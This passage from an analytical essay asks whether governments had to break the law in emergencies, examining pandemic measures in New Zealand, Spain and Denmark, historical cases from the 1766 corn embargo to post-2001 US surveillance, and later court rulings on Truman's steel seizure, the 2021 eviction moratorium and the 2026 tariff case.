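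Democracies also have more rules to break. About 60% of the constitutions that provide for a state of emergency give the legislature a role in declaring it, compared with 73% of those in democracies. In February 2021 the Czech lower house refused to extend the state of emergency. Three days later the government declared a new one at the request of regional governors, which many Czech lawyers thought bypassed the chamber's veto. An autocrat whose constitution required no vote would not have needed to bypass the legislature. The Czech parliament could also act quickly enough, since it passed a special pandemic act before the end of the month.

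Exposure, detection and stricter procedures seem likelier than need to explain why democracies broke the law more. The result about permissive provisions counts against the idea that their laws gave them too little power, as a similar result did for earlier emergencies. Need may still explain particular cases, and three well-documented ones, all from democracies, show how much depends on the details.

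### New Zealand's first nine days

On 23 March 2020, New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, announced that the country would lock down at midnight on 25 March. The director-general of health, Ashley Bloomfield, signed an order under the Health Act 1956 that closed most premises and banned gatherings in public places. The order did not require anyone to stay at home, but for the next nine days ministers and officials told New Zealanders that they had to, except for essential trips. On 3 April, Bloomfield signed an order that did require this.

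Andrew Borrowdale, a lawyer, took the government to court. In *Borrowdale v Director-General of Health*, decided in August 2020, three High Court judges upheld Bloomfield's orders but declared that the instruction to stay at home had been unlawful until 3 April. The instruction limited freedom of movement, assembly and association, and New Zealand's Bill of Rights Act allows such limits only if the law prescribes them. The judges had no doubt that staying at home was a necessary and proportionate response to the virus.

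This measure was justified but lacked legal authority for nine days, and the illegality was clearly avoidable. The order of 3 April used the same section of the Health Act as the first order, so Bloomfield could have imposed the requirement lawfully on 25 March by adding a few lines to a document he was already signing. Officials had two days' notice, so doing this would have delayed nothing and caused no deaths.

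The government's lawyers might have worried that a power to isolate or quarantine "persons" did not extend to an entire population. The High Court held that it did, and the Court of Appeal agreed in 2021. Parliament could have extended the power if necessary, since it was sitting on 25 March and passed other urgent pandemic legislation that day.

### Spain's state of alarm

Spain's constitution provides for states of alarm, exception and siege, in rising order of severity. Houlihan and Underwood note that it leaves the conditions for each to legislation. A 1981 statute names epidemics as a ground for a state of alarm, which the government can declare for 15 days without anyone else's approval. Pedro Sánchez's government did so on 14 March 2020 and confined people to their homes except for listed purposes, such as buying food or going to work. Congress, the lower house, extended the alarm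 six times, until 21 June.

In July 2021 Spain's Constitutional Court held, by six votes to five, that the lockdown was unconstitutional. During a state of alarm the government may limit rights, but it may suspend them only under a state of exception or siege. The majority thought the lockdown was so strict that it suspended freedom of movement. The dissenting judges thought it limited that freedom severely but did not suspend it, and that the government had used the emergency regime the legislature had designed for epidemics.

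If one judge had voted differently, this would be an ordinary use of a standing power. The majority held that the government should have declared a state of exception, which Congress must authorise first. Congress had just suspended its sittings because a member had caught the virus, but on 25 March it approved the first extension of the alarm, with most members voting remotely. With some effort, it could probably have voted within two or three days of 14 March.

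If infections were doubling every three days, roughly the rate in Spain at the time, a two-day delay would have meant about 59% more infections when the lockdown began (2^(2/3) ≈ 1.59). Obeying the law would have led to a smaller increase, because the government could have declared a state of alarm at once, closed schools, bars and most shops, and added the full confinement after the vote. At most, the first two or three days of confinement were unavoidably illegal. The government had weeks to authorize the rest properly, but it had no reason to, because it believed with good grounds that it was already acting lawfully.

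A state of exception can last only 60 days, including one extension, but the government had started to ease the confinement before then. The lawful route was also more drastic, because a state of exception can let the government suspend protections against searches and detention, although Congress could have refused to authorise that.

In October 2021, the court struck down part of a later state of alarm because Congress had extended it for six months at once. Congress had no comparable excuse for this, as it had voted about every two weeks during the spring of 2020.

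### Denmark's mink

On 4 November 2020 the Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, announced that farmers would have to kill every mink in the country, more than 15 million animals. The virus had spread to over 200 mink farms, and health authorities feared that a variant from the farms, known as cluster 5, would make vaccines less effective. Danish law let the authorities kill infected herds and herds near them, but not order farmers to kill healthy mink far from any infection. The food agency wrote to those farmers anyway, and police officers telephoned them with a script that implied they had no choice.

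The government admitted within days that it had lacked the authority. A commission of inquiry reported in June 2022 that the order was unlawful and that Frederiksen's announcement had been grossly misleading, though she had not known the order lacked a legal basis. It criticised several senior officials more severely.

Unlike New Zealand's government, which had failed to use a power it already had, Denmark's needed a new statute. It introduced a bill on 10 November and asked parliament to skip the usual waiting periods. That requires three quarters of the votes, and the opposition refused. Parliament passed the bill on 21 December, by which time most of the mink were dead. The danger also fell well short of the threat to the state that Denmark's doctrine of constitutional necessity requires.

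Still, the government had other options on 4 November. It could have continued killing herds in and around infected areas, restricted movement in the affected region, and offered the remaining farmers enough money to kill their animals voluntarily. Some would have refused, but many might have accepted rather than wait for a ban. The government could also have sought legislation earlier. Officials had been discussing a total cull since September, when the food ministry recognised that this would need a new law. A bill introduced at the beginning of October could have passed by early November even at the normal pace.

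The harm that waiting would have done is the hardest part to judge. On 19 November the health ministry announced that cluster 5 had most likely died out, so in hindsight a delay would have made little difference to that variant. Nobody knew this on 4 November, and a variant resistant to the first vaccines could have killed a great many people. Mink were also still infecting people with other variants. If officials had good reason to believe that only a total cull would work and that payments would not achieve one, the illegality looks closer to unavoidable. But the argument for killing healthy herds far from any outbreak was disputed from the start, and the opposition's refusal came partly from doubt that the government had made its case. On balance the illegality was probably avoidable, though this is much less certain than in New Zealand's case.

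### Weeks, hours and minutes

Evidence from the pandemic applies well to other emergencies that call for unfamiliar measures. Few legislators had imagined ordering a whole healthy population to stay indoors, yet most governments found or created a legal basis for it. This counts against the theory that law fails whenever something unforeseen happens. The pandemic is much less informative about emergencies that require a fast response, because almost every legislature had time to act.

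In discussing their own results, Ginsburg and Versteeg similarly argue that a pandemic ties the executive to other institutions, because information is scattered around the country, the danger develops slowly, and the national government needs local officials to carry out its policies. In a security crisis, a few people at the centre may hold most of the information and have to act on it alone. They think earlier theorists were wrong to treat security crises as the model for every emergency. It would also be a mistake to treat the pandemic as a model for an invasion.

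A survey of 106 countries is also weaker evidence than its size suggests. Governments copied one another, and research reported by idw found that neighbouring countries influenced each other's decisions to declare emergencies. More importantly, all 106 faced an emergency with the same timetable, so adding another hundred countries would provide more evidence about pandemics but none about missile attacks.

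An epidemic that doubles every three days grows by about 26% a day, or 1% an hour. If an official spends an hour finding the right statute and getting a signature, infections grow by 1%, which is harmful but usually acceptable. An hour's delay is too long when a hijacked plane is ten minutes from a city.

The important factor is how fast the danger develops, whether or not an enemy is behind it. If terrorists released a virus, it would be a security crisis, but parliament would have days or weeks to meet. A mayor downstream of a dam that burst without warning would have no more time than in an air raid.

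## Historical cases of acting without authority

No comparable survey of a hundred governments exists for emergencies that moved faster than the pandemic. Most of the evidence comes from histories of single crises, and the best-known ones are about leaders who broke the law. These histories can show whether officials had a lawful option and how long it would have taken to use, but not how often officials lacked one, because historians don't choose their cases at random.

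Suppose a country's officials break the law in 10 emergencies out of 1,000. If historians write one book each on half of the illegal responses but on only one in 200 of the lawful ones, they will produce about five books on each kind. Someone who reads all ten will think that officials break the law in half of all emergencies, when the true figure is 1%.

These stories can also be inaccurate about the law. A politician who saved lives looks bolder if he broke the law to do it, and a government's opponents have reasons to call its actions illegal. Some standard examples are disputed. Thomas Jefferson doubted that the Constitution let him buy Louisiana in 1803, but most later lawyers have thought it did. Critics say the Federal Reserve exceeded its powers in its 2008 rescues, though a statute allowed it to lend in "unusual and exigent circumstances".

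The five cases below are famous, so they are not a representative sample and can't be used to estimate how often emergencies have required governments to break the law. They are more useful for understanding why officials had no lawful option, in the cases where that was true.

### The grain embargo of 1766

Britain's harvest in 1766 was about 20% below average and the harvest on the Continent was much worse, so merchants began shipping large amounts of corn abroad. People feared starvation, and crowds rioted in over a hundred places in central and southern England. A temporary ban on exports had expired on 26 August. The king imposed a new one by proclamation on 26 September, on the unanimous advice of the Privy Council, his formal body of advisers. According to P. D. G. Thomas's history *George III*, the embargo was popular and the riots died down, although prices did not fall.

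The king had no power to impose the new ban on corn exports. The Bill of Rights of 1689 had declared it illegal for the Crown to suspend laws on its own authority, and the law let merchants export corn once the old ban expired. Some merchants prosecuted the customs officers who stopped their shipments.

Only Parliament could lawfully restore the ban, and it was not sitting. The king had prorogued it (suspended its meetings) until 16 September. The House of Lords Journal for September 1766 records that on that day, ten days before the proclamation, five lords read out a royal commission postponing the next meeting to 11 November. One of the five was Lord Camden, the Lord Chancellor, who later became the embargo's boldest defender.

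George Grenville, a former prime minister, thought ministers should have recalled Parliament. Lord Chatham, the prime minister, conceded that the embargo was "not strictly speaking legal", but said it would also have been illegal to summon Parliament before the appointed date. Thomas calls his arguments specious, but a recall would have gained little time. Camden described the embargo as at most a "forty days' tyranny", probably referring to the notice that custom then required before Parliament met for business. Forty days from 26 September is 5 November, only six days before the appointed date. During the wait, merchants would have gone on exporting corn for nearly six weeks from a country where people were already rioting over food.

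Camden also argued that necessity made the embargo legal. But Lord Campbell, a Victorian judge, argues in *Continuation of the Life of Lord Camden till he became an Ex-Chancellor* that Camden confused acts that the law permits in a case of necessity with acts that break the law for the public good. Parliament rejected Camden's view too. The minister who introduced a bill to indemnify those involved against legal liability disowned the doctrine. He had first proposed to cover only the officials who enforced the embargo, but the bill also covered the councillors who had advised it, which implied that they had broken the law as well.

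The embargo is therefore a good candidate for a case in which the government had to break the law. The main doubt is whether ministers should have let Parliament meet on 16 September. The old ban had expired three weeks earlier, and they knew exports were legal again. But if that meeting also required forty days' notice, they would have had to call it by 7 August, while the old ban was still in force.

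Parliament later filled this gap. A notice in The Gazette, the government's official newspaper, cites a 1795 act that let the king ban corn exports until six weeks into the next session. Under that act, the king could lawfully impose an embargo even when Parliament was away.

### The Treasury letters of 1847, 1857 and 1866

The Bank Charter Act of 1844 limited how many banknotes the Bank of England, then a private company, could issue. The Bank could back £14 million of notes with securities, but had to back any notes beyond that with gold. The Act also divided the Bank into an issue department, which supplied the notes, and a banking department, which lent from its own reserve of them. Huang and Thomas explain in *The ghost of crises past, present and future* that everyone wanted notes at once in a panic, so the banking department could run out while the issue department still held plenty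 of gold. As people saw the reserve shrink, they rushed to get notes before it was gone.

In three financial panics, the prime minister and the Chancellor of the Exchequer wrote to the Bank of England inviting it to exceed the Bank Charter Act's limit on issuing banknotes if it had to, and promised to ask Parliament to approve any breach afterwards. Ministers had no power to suspend the Act, although historians usually say that these letters did so. The Bank exceeded the limit only once.

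| Letter | Was Parliament sitting? | Did the Bank exceed the limit? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 October 1847 | No | No |
| 12 November 1857 | No | Yes |
| 11 May 1866 | Yes | No |

In 1847 the letter calmed the panic so quickly that the Bank did not need to use it. In 1866 the Bank used a trick to stay within the limit. *The politics of last resort lending and the Overend & Gurney crisis* (Schneider, 2021) reconstructs it from bankers' recollections. Each evening the Bank borrowed spare notes from London banks and returned them the next morning. One bank lent it between £80,000 and £200,000 a night for about three weeks. The Bank had a commercial motive, because it would have owed the Treasury any profit on lending above the limit.

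A minister who promises to propose a bill is not obviously breaking the law, and William Gladstone, the chancellor in 1866, described his letter as a conditional promise of this kind (Hansard, 17 May 1866). The letters of 1847 and 1866 therefore fit best under lawful improvisation, though not comfortably. Sir Robert Peel, whose government had passed the 1844 Act, said in 1847 that it had been better "to authorise a violation of the law" than to risk the consequences of doing nothing.

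A breach in 1866 could probably have been avoided, because both Houses were in session and Parliament could have passed a short bill within a day or two. Gladstone announced the letter to the House of Commons on the evening of the panic, after the Bank's reserve had fallen in one day from nearly £6 million to a little over £3 million (Hansard, 11 May 1866).

The 1857 crisis is the hard case because the Bank of England technically broke the law. The Chancellor, Sir George Cornewall Lewis, gave a detailed account of the crisis, recorded in Hansard for 4 December 1857. A financial collapse in America ruined firms that traded there, and several large British banks failed. By 11 November the Bank's banking department had only £957,000 of notes left, against £12.9 million of private deposits. After the government's letter of 12 November, the Bank moved £2 million of extra notes from the issue department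 to the banking department. The technical breach was the full £2 million, but the excess held by the public peaked at £928,000 on 20 November and was gone by 1 December.

The lawful route was to summon Parliament, which by then needed only fourteen days' notice. If ministers had done so on 12 November, it could have met on the 26th. Lewis proposed the indemnity bill on 4 December, and Hansard records its third reading in the Commons five days later. At that speed the Commons would have finished on 1 December, after the excess had disappeared. Without the letter, Lewis said, the Bank would have had to stop making new loans at once, and by then it was the only institution in London still making them. It might also have had to delay paying its depositors, though he thought this unlikely.

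Ministers might have had lawful options. If they had summoned Parliament on 27 October, when the first large bank failed, it could have met two days before the letter. But Lewis said ministers had no reason at the time to think they would need to break the law, and an emergency session to raise the note limit could easily have started the panic it was meant to prevent. The Bank could also have tried the overnight borrowing that worked in 1866. Ten banks lending £100,000 each would have covered the excess. It is hard to know whether frightened bankers would have agreed, especially without a letter from the government to reassure them.

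The 1844 Act already let the Bank take over some of the note issue of country banks that had stopped issuing notes, but this power was too small to help. By 1857 it had raised the limit by only £475,000. The Chancellor told the Commons on 26 November 1847 that the Bank had not applied to use the power that year (Hansard).

Parliament could have written an emergency exception into the Act. William Cotton, the Bank's governor in 1844, testified that he had raised the possibility of such a crisis with Peel that year. Peel replied that if someone had to take "a grave responsibility", he expected that men would be found to take it. He was relying on something like Gross's proposal, in which officials break the law openly and then ask for approval. The people in office in November 1857 probably could not have avoided breaking the law, but only because the Act's drafters had chosen to give them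 no lawful alternative.

The arrangement worked quite well. According to Huang and Thomas, people came to expect a letter in every panic, and that expectation was probably enough to limit the pressure on the Bank in 1878 and 1890. In 1928 Parliament passed an act that let the Treasury approve a higher limit.

### Lincoln before Congress met

On 12 April 1861 Confederate forces opened fire on Fort Sumter, a federal fort in South Carolina. Congress was not in session. On 15 April President Abraham Lincoln summoned it to meet on 4 July, and he fought the rebellion without it for the 80 days in between. The legal basis for his measures varied widely, though writers often treat the period as a single example of necessary lawbreaking.

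| Measure | Legal basis at the time | Closest class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calling up 75,000 militia, 15 April | Militia Act of 1795 | Standing power |
| Blockading southern ports, from 19 April | The president's disputed power to fight a war without a declaration | Lawful improvisation |
| Giving Treasury money to private agents, about 20 April | None | Partly unavoidable illegality |
| Suspending habeas corpus, from 27 April | A constitutional clause that doesn't say who may use it | Disputed |
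| Enlarging the army and navy, 3 May | None | Avoidable illegality |

The 1795 act clearly authorized the militia call. It let the president call up as many militiamen as he thought necessary against a rebellion too strong for the courts and marshals, but none had to serve for more than three months in a year.

The legality of the blockade was less certain, because a blockade is an act of war and the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. The government argued that the president could fight a war that the other side had begun. In 1863 the Supreme Court accepted this argument by five votes to four, so it was at least defensible.

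Lincoln had no comparable defence for enlarging the armed forces. He called for about 42,000 volunteers to serve for up to three years, and added nearly 23,000 men to the regular army and 18,000 to the navy. The Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies, and no statute had delegated that power to the president. Lincoln told Congress in July that he had taken these steps "whether strictly legal or not", and trusted it to ratify them. Congress ratified them on 6 August.

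On 19 April 1861 a mob in Baltimore attacked soldiers on their way to Washington, and for about a week the capital had no direct railway link with the North. Lincoln suspected that many federal officials were disloyal, so he had the Treasury advance $2 million to three private citizens in New York to pay for arms and supplies. The Constitution forbids spending that Congress has not approved. Lincoln could have bought part of what he needed lawfully, because an act passed in March let the army and navy order clothing, food and transport before Congress had voted the money. But the act did not cover weapons or cash advances to private citizens.

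Habeas corpus is the right of a prisoner to have a court decide whether his detention is lawful. The Constitution allows its suspension when public safety requires it in a rebellion or invasion, but does not specify who may suspend it. The clause is in the article on Congress, which suggests that the power belongs to Congress. Lincoln, who suspended it himself, argued that the framers could not have intended a danger to go unchecked until Congress met, since a rebellion might prevent it from meeting at all. His suspension was illegal from the start unless the Constitution gave the president that power.

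How much of the illegality was unavoidable depends on whether Congress could have met before July. Lincoln had some reasons to wait. Members could not easily reach Washington during the last week of April, and border states such as Kentucky and Maryland had not yet elected their representatives. Meeting without them might have pushed those states towards secession. But most northern states had chosen their representatives, enough for a quorum, and most of them could have reached Washington by train within a few days once the route was open. The Confederate Congress, which was admittedly much smaller, met on 29 April, seventeen days after Jefferson Davis summoned it.

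The middle of May therefore seems a realistic date for an emergency session. Lincoln also had a legal reason to avoid an early session, because under the 1795 act his authority to use the militia would expire thirty days after Congress next met. But Congress could have extended that authority on its first day.

The enlargement of the army was avoidable. If Congress had met in mid-May, Lincoln would have had to delay it by about two weeks, but he could have called up more militia in the meantime, and the first major battle was not until 21 July. The payments for weapons are the best candidate for unavoidable illegality, because Lincoln had to arm soldiers while the capital was cut off and no legislature could have met there. If only Congress could suspend habeas corpus, the first two or three weeks of the suspension may also have been unavoidable. Lack of time is a poor excuse for continuing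 the suspension after that, since Congress sat for a month that summer without authorising any suspension and did not pass a statute on the subject until March 1863.

### The Hamburg flood of 1962

On the night of 16 February 1962, a storm surge broke through Hamburg's dykes, killing more than 300 people. Helmut Schmidt, the senator in charge of the city's police and later West German chancellor, took over the emergency staff the next morning and asked the army for help. He later said repeatedly that this had broken the constitution. Germans still use the case as an example of a leader who put lives before rules. Of the five cases, it most resembles the mayor and the flooded hospital.

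Stubbe da Luz (2022), in *Auf dem Weg zum Nationalmythos*, quotes Article 143, which Schmidt had supposedly broken. From 1956 to 1968, it allowed only a law meeting the requirements for a constitutional amendment to set the conditions for using the armed forces in an internal emergency. No such law existed in 1962, so if a flood counted as an internal emergency in this sense, the army had no authority to help. But Article 35 required all federal and state authorities to assist one another, without excluding the army.

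Reiner Lehberger, Schmidt's biographer, thinks Article 35 was enough to make the use of soldiers lawful. In an interview for the Hamburger Abendblatt's *Schmidt als Krisenmanager* (2022), he says that the constitution did not provide for the army to intervene inside the country, but that helping another authority was both lawful and customary. Bremen, Lower Saxony and Schleswig-Holstein had been using soldiers since the day before. Lehberger admires how Schmidt ran the rescue, but thinks Schmidt exaggerated his own role as he grew older.

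*Giganten-Kult als Hypothek* (2021), by the Hamburg historian Stubbe da Luz, finds that soldiers were already rescuing people in Hamburg by about one in the morning. Schmidt's telegram to the army went out at 9.09 and mentioned that the local garrison was at work. Stubbe da Luz found no sign that it brought in any additional units. He also found that for several weeks after the flood, Schmidt insisted that he had broken no law and that the country needed no new ones, but at the end of March began to say that he had acted in an emergency beyond the law. Stubbe da Luz thinks Schmidt wanted to make his name as an expert on new emergency legislation, a draft of which the government had published in 1960.

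Other accounts support Schmidt's later version. The German armed forces' history on the Bundeswehr website describes him as "not constitutionally authorised" to call in the army. It adds that the constitution did not mention military help in natural disasters until a 1968 amendment, which the flood helped bring about. The historian Meik Woyke, who runs the foundation that preserves Schmidt's memory, wrote in 2018 that Schmidt had undoubtedly violated the constitution. Another historian, Felix Mauch, thinks favourable press coverage hid the breach at the time.

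The 1962 rescue belongs under lawful improvisation, because the view that the law allowed it was at least defensible. Three neighbouring states and the army's own commanders acted as though disaster relief was lawful, and hardly anyone objected. The best evidence that the rescue was unlawful is the 1968 amendment, which would have been unnecessary if the old text had been clear, but legislatures often spell out powers that officials already have.

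If that reading was wrong, breaking the law was unavoidable, because nobody could have amended the constitution overnight and waiting would have left people to drown or freeze on their roofs. But the soldiers who were already at work while Schmidt was asleep would then have broken it first. The rescue did not depend on Schmidt's willingness to break the law under either reading.

Hamburg is also an example of selection bias. Officials in the neighbouring states asked for soldiers earlier than Schmidt did, but few people know their names. Journalists and film-makers kept repeating Schmidt's version because it had an obvious hero. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, two leading German news outlets asked which politician would be the new Helmut Schmidt.

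### Warrantless surveillance after September 2001

On 4 October 2001, 23 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, President George W. Bush secretly authorised a surveillance programme. It let the National Security Agency intercept calls and emails between the United States and other countries without a court order if the agency suspected a link to terrorism. The agency also collected communications records in bulk. The public learned of the programme in December 2005, when the *New York Times* reported part of it.

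The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 required an order from a special court for most foreign intelligence wiretaps inside the United States. Congress stated that this act and the ordinary wiretap laws were the only lawful ways to conduct this surveillance, and made it a crime for officials to conduct it without authorization under those laws.

The act already provided for emergencies. The attorney general could approve a wiretap at once and apply to the court within 24 hours, a limit Congress extended to 72 hours in December 2001 and to seven days in 2008. A separate provision allowed surveillance without court orders for fifteen days after a declaration of war. Congress did not formally declare war in 2001, but it authorised military force in a resolution that Bush signed on 18 September. Even if that had counted as a declaration, the fifteen days would have ended on 3 October,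 the day before the programme began.

Officials said that the emergency procedure was too slow. Before approving a wiretap, the attorney general had to be satisfied that the case would meet the court's standard of probable cause to believe that the target was a foreign power or its agent. Lawyers therefore had to assemble and review evidence for each target. The complaint was reasonable, but speed was only part of the problem. The programme used a lower standard than the court's, and a procedure that required approval for each target could not have authorised bulk collection. To run the programme lawfully, the government needed Congress to change the law.

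Congress was sitting, eager to help, and already working on the Patriot Act, which amended the same surveillance statute in several places. The Senate passed the final version by 98 votes to one, and Bush signed it on 26 October. The administration did not ask Congress to include the programme's powers. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales said in 2005 that some members of Congress had advised that such an amendment would be difficult, if not impossible, to get.

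If Congress would have refused to authorise the programme, the government had no lawful way to run it, however much time it had. But a refusal would have been evidence against the programme, since Congress was responsible for deciding how much privacy Americans should give up for security. Congress probably would not have refused. In 2007 and 2008 it passed laws that allowed much of what the programme had done, even though fear of another attack had faded and the public knew about the abuses.

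The administration also had a reason to avoid a public debate, which could have revealed to terrorists how the agency was tracking them. That risk better justifies vague wording and closed hearings than bypassing Congress. Terrorists already knew the United States tapped telephones, and Congress could have amended the legal standard without describing any technique.

The government's lawyers argued that the resolution on military force had authorised the programme, and that the president had the constitutional power to order it even without the resolution. If either argument is right, Bush was using a power he already had. The first is hard to reconcile with the fifteen-day provision, which suggests that Congress had considered wartime surveillance and decided to allow only a short exception. The second is harder to settle because it depends on how far Congress may limit the president's power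 to gather intelligence on an enemy.

If the programme was illegal, the government could have avoided breaking the law. The first three weeks, before the Patriot Act became law, are perhaps excusable, although officials had already had more than three weeks since the attacks to seek authority. The programme then continued outside the statute for over five years.

### What the harder cases have in common

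| Case | Closest class | Main doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grain embargo, 1766 | Unavoidable illegality | Ministers had postponed Parliament ten days earlier |
| Treasury letters | Unavoidable illegality in 1857, lawful improvisation in 1847 and 1866 | The Bank might have stayed within the limit in 1857 by borrowing notes |
| Lincoln, April to July 1861 | Mixed, with unavoidable illegality mainly in the first few weeks | Congress could probably have met in May |
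| Hamburg flood, 1962 | Lawful improvisation | Article 143 may have barred the army from helping |
| US surveillance after 2001 | Avoidable illegality | The president may have had constitutional authority |

In all three cases where there is a good argument that the government had to break the law, the legislature was not sitting. The dangers developed over days or weeks. A modern parliament can usually act that quickly, but recalling a legislature took about forty days in 1766, fourteen in 1857 and perhaps a month in 1861. If members could have assembled as quickly as the British Parliament did for the steel bill in 2025, fast-track legislation would probably have authorized most of these measures.

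The executive often had some control over whether the legislature was absent. The king's ministers postponed Parliament in 1766, and Lincoln chose the July date for Congress to meet in 1861. Researchers who code such cases should therefore check who sent the legislature home and who decided when it would return. Otherwise they could classify an illegal act as unavoidable even though the leader had delayed the session that would have made it unnecessary.

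Whether the legislature was sitting also affected how officials behaved afterwards. In 1766, 1857 and 1861, when it was not sitting, they acted in public and then asked it to approve or indemnify what they had done. The surveillance programme began while Congress was sitting and depended on most members not knowing about it.

Governments today probably need to break the law less often than these older cases suggest, because legislatures tend to close the gaps that a crisis exposes. Parliament gave the king the power to ban corn exports and the Treasury the power to raise the note limit, and the German constitution now expressly allows soldiers to help in a flood. A legislature can still be unavailable after it has been dissolved or attacked, but ordinary recesses and slow travel are much less of an obstacle than they were.

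Officials had at least several hours to act in each of the five crises. The Hamburg flood left the least time, and the army had a plausible legal basis for its response. Famous cases therefore provide little evidence about emergencies that leave only minutes to act, when even a legislature already in session would be too slow.

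## What courts and inquiries found afterwards

Judging whether officials had to break the law usually means guessing what would have happened if they had obeyed it. Courts sometimes reduce the guesswork by stopping an emergency measure while the danger is still present. If the measure was the only way to prevent some harm, the harm should follow, and anyone can check whether it did.

When officials stay within the law during an emergency, the aftermath is more informative if the predicted harm never comes. In that case, they probably overestimated the danger or dealt with it lawfully, and either way they didn't need to break the law. If the harm does come, the illegal measure may have been necessary, but it might not have worked, or officials may have neglected a lawful alternative.

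Suppose there is a 20% chance that a measure was necessary. Suppose also that when a court orders the measure stopped, harm follows 90% of the time if it was necessary and 30% of the time if it was not. The chance that the measure was necessary then falls to about 3% if no harm follows, and rises to only about 43% if harm does.

### The steel seizure of 1952

In the spring of 1952, while the United States was fighting in Korea, its steel companies and steelworkers had failed for months to agree on wages. On 4 April the union gave notice of a national strike to begin just after midnight on 9 April. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), President Harry Truman believed a stoppage "would immediately jeopardize our national defense". A few hours before the deadline, he ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills.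 Justice Hugo Black, writing for the majority, summarised the government's position that the seizure was necessary to avert a "national catastrophe".

No statute authorised the seizure, but Truman had a lawful way to postpone the strike. Under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, a president could ask a court to forbid a strike for 80 days. The American Institute in Taiwan's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v Sawyer (1952)* recounts that Truman had opposed the act when Congress passed it and refused to use it. He also did not ask Congress for special legislation. Justice Harold Burton, who agreed with the majority, pointed out that Congress had provided "at least two procedures" for an emergency of this kind. Two other statutes allowed the government to seize plants, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions. Its lawyers called the procedure in one of these statutes too cumbersome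 and slow for the crisis.

The union sided with Truman. In their *Brief for the United Steelworkers of America, CIO as Amicus Curiae* (1952), Goldberg, Harris and colleagues argued that Truman's decision not to use the Taft-Hartley Act did not reduce his powers. The union had already delayed its strike for 99 days at the government's request, and an order under the act would have made its members wait nearly as long again. A second delay would have been hard on the workers, but that doesn't show that the government lacked a lawful way to keep the mills running.

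An 80-day court order under the Taft-Hartley Act might have kept the steel mills running for longer than the 1952 seizure did. The Supreme Court ruled against the seizure on 2 June, 55 days after it began. An order obtained in the second week of April would have lasted until about the end of June. The act required a board of inquiry to report first, so there might have been a gap of a few days before the order took effect.

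The steelworkers walked out on the day of the ruling and stayed out for 53 days. American steel production fell from about 105 million tons in 1951 to 93 million in 1952. In July the army closed its largest shell factory for lack of steel, and the defence secretary, Robert Lovett, said no enemy could have crippled production so badly. The harm was serious, but less than the catastrophe the government had forecast. American forces kept fighting from existing stocks, and the front line in Korea barely moved. The army had already been rationing some artillery shells there before the strike, so it is hard to know how much of the later shortage the strike caused.

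Throughout the strike, Truman could lawfully have sought a court order under the Taft-Hartley Act to send the steelworkers back to work. The illegal seizure was therefore avoidable, and obeying the law need not have led to most of the harm that followed the ruling. On 10 June he asked Congress for authority to seize the mills. The Senate voted the same day to ask him to use Taft-Hartley instead, and he again declined. The steelworkers might have defied a court order, as coal miners had done in 1950. But they would probably have obeyed, because they had gone back to work in May at Truman's request after a short walkout over a lower court's ruling.

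### The eviction moratorium of 2021

In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, banned landlords from evicting tenants who could not pay their rent because of the pandemic. It reasoned that people who lost their homes would crowd in with others and spread the virus. It based the ban on a 1944 statute about controlling disease through measures such as fumigation and pest extermination.

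The Supreme Court let the ban continue in June 2021 by five votes to four. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who cast the deciding vote, thought the ban was illegal but voted to leave it in place because it was due to expire in a few weeks and that time would help officials distribute rental aid. He added that any further extension would need a new statute.

On 29 July 2021, two days before the federal ban on evictions expired, President Joe Biden asked Congress to extend it. The House of Representatives left for its summer recess without doing so. On 3 August the CDC imposed a narrower ban covering places with high infection rates. Biden acknowledged that most of the constitutional scholars he had heard from doubted the new ban was lawful, but said that litigation would give officials time to pay out more rental aid. The Supreme Court blocked the new ban on 26 August by six votes to three.

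In early August, about 3.5 million people said in a Census Bureau survey that they were likely to face eviction within two months. Analysts at Goldman Sachs expected landlords to evict about 750,000 households by the end of the year if the ban ended.

Eviction cases rose slowly after the ruling. The Eviction Lab, a research group at Princeton University, tracked court filings in about 30 cities and several states and found that they stayed roughly 40% below their pre-pandemic average for the rest of 2021. American landlords normally file about 3.6 million cases a year, or 1.2 million in four months. If the rest of the country followed the same pattern, landlords filed about 720,000 cases between September and December. Fewer than half of filings usually end in an eviction, so the number of evictions was probably well below the forecast.

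Rental aid is a large part of the explanation. Congress had approved more than $46 billion, but states and cities had paid out only about $5 billion by the end of July, rising to about $20 billion by the end of the year. California, New York and some other states also kept their own restrictions on evictions for a while. These were all lawful substitutes for the federal ban, although nobody can say exactly how many evictions each prevented.

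Filings are an imperfect measure because they miss tenants who leave as soon as the landlord threatens to sue. Many landlords had also kept filing cases during the ban, so ending it changed less than the forecasts assumed. Evictions were only part of the predicted harm. One study estimated that when states lifted their own bans in 2020, about 10,700 more people died of COVID-19. Deaths after August 2021 are much harder to estimate, because vaccines had changed the risk and a new variant was spreading anyway.

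The August ban lasted 23 days, and officials paid out about $2 billion in rental aid that month, so the ban probably kept some families in their homes. But if Congress was willing to act, the government could have imposed the ban lawfully. Kavanaugh had given it a month's notice that it needed a statute, and Biden let almost all of that month pass before asking Congress for one. If Congress would have refused even an earlier request, the government had no lawful way to impose the ban nationally. As with warrantless surveillance, though, a refusal would have counted against the claim that the measure was justified.

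### The tariff ruling of 2026

In 2025 President Trump declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits. He argued that these emergencies let him impose tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which presidents normally use for sanctions (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). In August 2025 the government's lawyers warned an appeals court that losing the tariffs could cause an economic collapse like the one in 1929.

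On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorise tariffs. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* explains that the majority treated the president's power under the act to "regulate" imports as separate from the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress. The government had collected more than $130 billion under the invalid tariffs, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. It imposed replacements under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 "within hours" of the ruling.

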